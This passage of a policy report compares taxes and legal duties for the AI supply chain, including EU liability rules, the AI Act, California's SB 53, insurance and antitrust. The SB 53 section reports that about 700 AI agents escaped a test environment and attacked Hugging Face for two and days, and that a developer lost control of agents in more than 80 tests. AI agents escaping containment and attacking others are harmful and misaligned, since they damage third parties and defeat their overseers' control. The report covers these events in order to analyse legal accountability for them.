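| Purchased compute | Developers and others who rent machines | Data centres that developers own | Developers that rent, and their customers |
| Data-centre power | Data-centre operators | Differences in harm between places and fuels | Cloud customers, then users |
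| Profits above a threshold | The most profitable firms | Developers that make a loss | Mostly shareholders |
| Company shares | Large AI companies, in stock | Companies founded later | Existing shareholders |

The last column assumes competition between sellers. As the same-tax example showed, the burden moves to suppliers when factories are full, whoever formally pays.

A token tax suits harms that grow with use, such as lost payroll taxes when firms replace staff with AI, but it is poorly suited to AI acceleration. According to Epoch AI's figures, research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. A tax on tokens sold to customers would have covered none of this research. It would slow research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that funds it. Companies could also avoid the tax by running an open model on their own machines.

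A tax on purchased compute would cover training, but it would favour companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, over those that rent. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use too. That would require a fixed charge per unit of compute, because a company using its own machines pays no price on which to base a percentage. A fixed charge would also be fairer to developers that have to rent at short notice, since they would owe more tax for the same machines under a percentage tax. Either version could discourage a hospital-software firm from adapting a general model to its patients, even if the extra training made the product safer.

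Taxing electricity is a suitable way to address pollution, but as a way to slow AI it also charges banks and film-streaming services that don't develop AI. A rate that varied with location and fuel would be better than Virginia's flat rate, though operators could still move abroad.

Taxes on profits and shares are less directly tied to any particular harm. Anthropic, a leading developer, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax on that quarter's profits would have raised nothing from it but a great deal from Nvidia. A share tax, such as the one-time levy in Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would apply even to a company that makes no profit. If a company with 100 shares had to issue ten more to a public fund, someone who owned 1% of it would then own 0.91%. That loss would be the same however many chips the company bought afterwards, so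 the tax would not slow the company's growth, and the public fund would gain from that growth.

Such taxes could still pay for useful things. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Virginia's electricity tax could raise sixty times as much in a year. But Faivre and Cen warn that revenue reaches the people harmed, or the inspectors, only if the law reserves it for them, and that companies will lobby for exemptions. Virginia's cap and its surviving tax break suggest the warning is realistic.

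### How closely each charge follows the harm

From best to worst, the instruments rank as follows:

1. **Paying for one's own power lines.** SB Energy's $4.2 billion is the cost itself, so nobody has to estimate it.
2. **Minimum bills for reserved capacity.** Utilities build for the capacity that developers reserve, so Ohio's charge follows the cost closely until the contract ends.
3. **Fees on generators by emission standard.** The Virginia Senate's proposal would have followed how dirty the equipment was, but not how often it ran or who lived downwind.
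4. **A flat tax on electricity.** Pollution rises with use, but a kilowatt-hour can do several times as much damage in one place as in another.
5. **A charge per unit of all compute.** Compute accounts for much of AI progress, so this is the closest of the taxes to acceleration. It ranks below the electricity tax because the same chip can train a stronger model or test its safety, and people disagree about whether acceleration is harmful at all.
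6. **Export limits based on a chip's performance.** They follow what a chip can do, but smuggling and foreign rentals separate the buyer on the licence from the eventual user.
7. **A tax on purchased compute.** It follows the same activity as a charge on all compute, but only for those who rent.
8. **A tax on tokens.** It follows sales to users and misses the research behind the next model.
9. **A share of chip revenue.** It rises with the price, which depends on scarcity and market power more than on danger.
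10. **Taxes on profits or shares.** A company can owe the same amount after a year of careful work as after a year of reckless work, so these taxes suit governments that want to share the gains from AI rather than change how companies build it.

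## What happened when legal duties were placed on links of the chain

Governments can also influence suppliers without charging for each unit they use or imposing a minimum bill like Ohio's, which is owed whether or not anyone is harmed. A court can make a firm pay after its product injures someone, a regulator can require safety work before the sale, and a law can protect an employee who reports a danger. Most such rules for AI are less than two years old, so there is plenty of evidence about what they require but much less about their effects.

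### Europe's new rules for defective software

European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so any claim about its effect on AI companies is still a prediction. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

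Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one covers it, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also covers intangible components, and a language model inside a medical tool can count as one. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its maker. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a paid product is liable for that product.

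*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts will consider how people could foreseeably use a product and whether it keeps learning after the sale. Since patients and consumers can rarely inspect a model, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses.

When several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the others under national law.

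The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a translator's loss of work to AI, a family's exposure to a data centre's exhaust, or a developer's effect on the pace of AI progress.

### A missed tumour

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes an AI tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer and contains another company's model. Suppose a specialist builds such a tool by adapting a developer's general model, and a European hospital uses it. The tool misses a tumour, the patient's treatment starts a year late, and a court sets the damages at €600,000.

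| Link | Duties before the injury | Liability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to the specialist | Liable as a component maker if a defect in the model made the tool defective |
| Specialist | Test the tool, manage its risks and monitor its performance | Liable as the tool's maker, even if it was careful |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions and have trained staff oversee the tool | Liable under national law, usually only if its staff were careless |

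Contracts can shift the loss between these firms. Developers' standard terms commonly cap their liability to a business customer at the fees it paid in the previous year. If the flaw was in the base model and the specialist had paid €40,000 in fees that year, it could recover only €40,000 from the developer and would bear the other €560,000 itself.

The patient never signed that contract, so they can sue the developer for the full €600,000. The developer may have made the specialist promise to reimburse it, but if the specialist has only €200,000, the developer still loses €400,000. Joint liability gives a developer a reason to check on customers that could not pay for the harm themselves. The developer has less reason to check if the flaw came only from the specialist's design, because a component maker is not liable for such flaws.

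Hospitals are in a different position because they use products rather than make them. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. It ruled that the old directive did not cover the hospital, but that France could still hold the hospital liable without proof of fault. A patient's rights against a hospital may therefore differ between countries even when the same tool fails in the same way.

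*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The €600,000 compensates one patient. If the base model is at fault, patients at other hospitals remain in danger until the developer corrects it, and a developer that pays only €40,000 has much less reason to correct it than one that pays the full amount.

### How the AI Act divides the work

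The EU AI Act assigns the duties in the table's middle column. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and give the firms that build on them the information they need. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must normally also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Firms that sell high-risk systems, such as medical or hiring tools, and organisations that use them each have their own duties.

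A company takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system, or turns somebody else's ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then help with information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so a provider can avoid some work by adding a sentence to its terms.

Under European Commission guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. A specialist that uses 10²¹ operations is at one ten-thousandth of the threshold, but it still has the duties of a system provider if it sells a medical tool.

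| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine their developers |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

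The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were not ready. Makers of X-ray tools already have to meet medical-device rules, so the delay does not leave them unregulated. It may also help that the EU started with the developer, because in the game that Laufer and colleagues studied, a weak safety floor backfired when it applied mainly to the specialist.

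The clearest response from developers so far has been to sign the EU's voluntary code for complying with the model rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The signatures don't show whether any model became safer.

### California's law and the attack it did not cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and defines "large" developers as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state risk assessments, every three months by default, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act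 Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the maximum penalty under California's AI safety law at $1 million per violation. A company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 takes in that much in about eight minutes. The law also "does not create new liability" for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

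In an early dispute over whether OpenAI had kept its own promises, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that the company had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *Fortune*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

A more serious test came in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, for two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, which its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers a mistake. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), regulators may learn little even from a reportable incident, because state laws don't specify what investigation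 must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to rights that a whole community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* comes close to Pigou's idea of an external cost when it argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to defend themselves against AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

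The case raises the question of whether a developer owes the public care while it is still testing a model. Product liability would be a poor fit, because OpenAI had not yet put the experimental models on sale. The case also raises the question of how far nuisance law extends. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts ruled that promoting lead paint for homes had created a public nuisance. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law should not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's complaint may fit traditional law more easily because it is about OpenAI's own experiments rather than what its customers did.

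The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counts each incident as one violation, the total is about $400,000. If it finds that OpenAI misled a million users and counts each user as one violation, the total is $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

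OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Through the investigation, the state learned of more than 50 others, although Bonta says the company refused to provide details. The suit can't have caused the tighter test environments that OpenAI announced in August, before Bonta's investigation became public. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right, that is a reason for a rule that covers every laboratory, but it doesn't justify how OpenAI ran its tests.

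Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Personal liability could influence an executive even when the company can easily afford the fine.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety plans that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his administration proposed mandatory standards, outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom has already signed laws on independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

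Other states have copied California without waiting to see whether SB 53 reduces risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. That aim is reasonable, but the Hugging Face attack shows how a narrow definition can exclude the evidence legislators most need.

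### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular cost, but insurers are still deciding whether to offer that cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Specialists such as Munich Re and Armilla sell policies that cover some AI failures.

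An insurer may exclude AI losses without thinking AI is unusually dangerous. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $80 million and $120 million, so it can charge each business a little over $10,000.

If all 10,000 businesses use the same base model and one flaw would hit them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Sharing a model doesn't change the average loss, but the insurer has to keep far more money available. If investors want 8% a year for providing $10 billion, that adds $80,000 to each business's premium. Most of the premium would come from sharing a model, which no single customer can change.

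Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Liability is partly meant to discourage the riskiest uses, but a shortage of insurance may also stop uses whose benefits exceed their harm.

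### Does due-diligence law reach data workers?

Supply-chain due-diligence laws require large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and try to stop them. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive covers services as well as goods, and its list of rights includes fair wages and safe working conditions. A developer that buys data labelling from Kenya could therefore have to investigate the labellers' pay and distress.

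The EU cut the law back in early 2026, and companies don't have to comply with that duty until July 2029. The law now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover within the EU. The largest American developers could be covered, but many smaller buyers of data will not be. The EU also dropped its common rule on when victims can sue, leaving that to national law.

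In 2019 unions used France's older law to demand that Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that also moderates online content, address conditions in Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The company signed a global agreement on workers' rights with the union federation UNI in December 2022, three weeks after its shares fell by about a third in a day when Colombia announced an investigation into the treatment of its moderators. The French law gave the unions a way to complain, but investors' reaction to the investigation may have contributed more to the agreement.

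### Protecting people who report a danger

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify, and a freelancer who tests the model through a data company does not. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect people who work for contractors and suppliers.

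The best-documented success at an AI company came before these laws. In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, and the company dropped the condition because the press exposed it, not because of a legal right. There is no official count yet of how many employees have used SB 53, because California's attorney general doesn't have to publish yearly summaries of reports under it until January 2027.

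Evidence from other industries suggests that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees revealed 41% of the fraud cases in its sample from American health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward. A researcher with $10 million in shares could lose $1 million if a report lowered the share price by 10%, and a ban on retaliation would not replace that money.

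### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Antitrust law may also make it harder for developers to work together on being more careful. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

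American antitrust law requires evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Several executives can each say that slower progress would be wise without agreeing to anything, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of private commitments.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down would be harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that barred engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Under antitrust law, judges mainly consider harm to customers, who might get worse models for the same price. They have little room to weigh benefits to people outside the market, who would receive much of the benefit of a slowdown.

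Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that want to share test results or warnings about attacks, but it would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. A narrow exemption could stop lawsuits like theirs, though companies might use it to hide an agreement on prices. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would avoid both problems, because developers would not have to agree among themselves.

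### The burden on small firms

Critics argue that all these duties favour large companies. Compliance costs of $300,000 a year would take 15% of revenue from a specialist with $2 million in sales, but 0.015% from a company with $2 billion. Brown warns that small firms selling directly to customers may also lack the power or access to fix problems in the models they use.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the EU's privacy regulation took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to smaller rivals. The number of suppliers that websites used had recovered by the end of the year.

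Legislators can reduce the burden by placing duties further upstream. SB 53's heaviest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's one-third rule exempts nearly every specialist from the duties of a model developer. The new product directive also lets a larger customer waive its right to recover damages from a small software maker.

The maker of the X-ray tool gets no such exemption from claims by patients, who lose as much when a small company's product fails as when a large one's does. Brown recommends that regulators require information to flow up and down the chain. If the developer had to share its test results and respond to reported faults, the specialist could prevent some injuries it would otherwise have to pay for.
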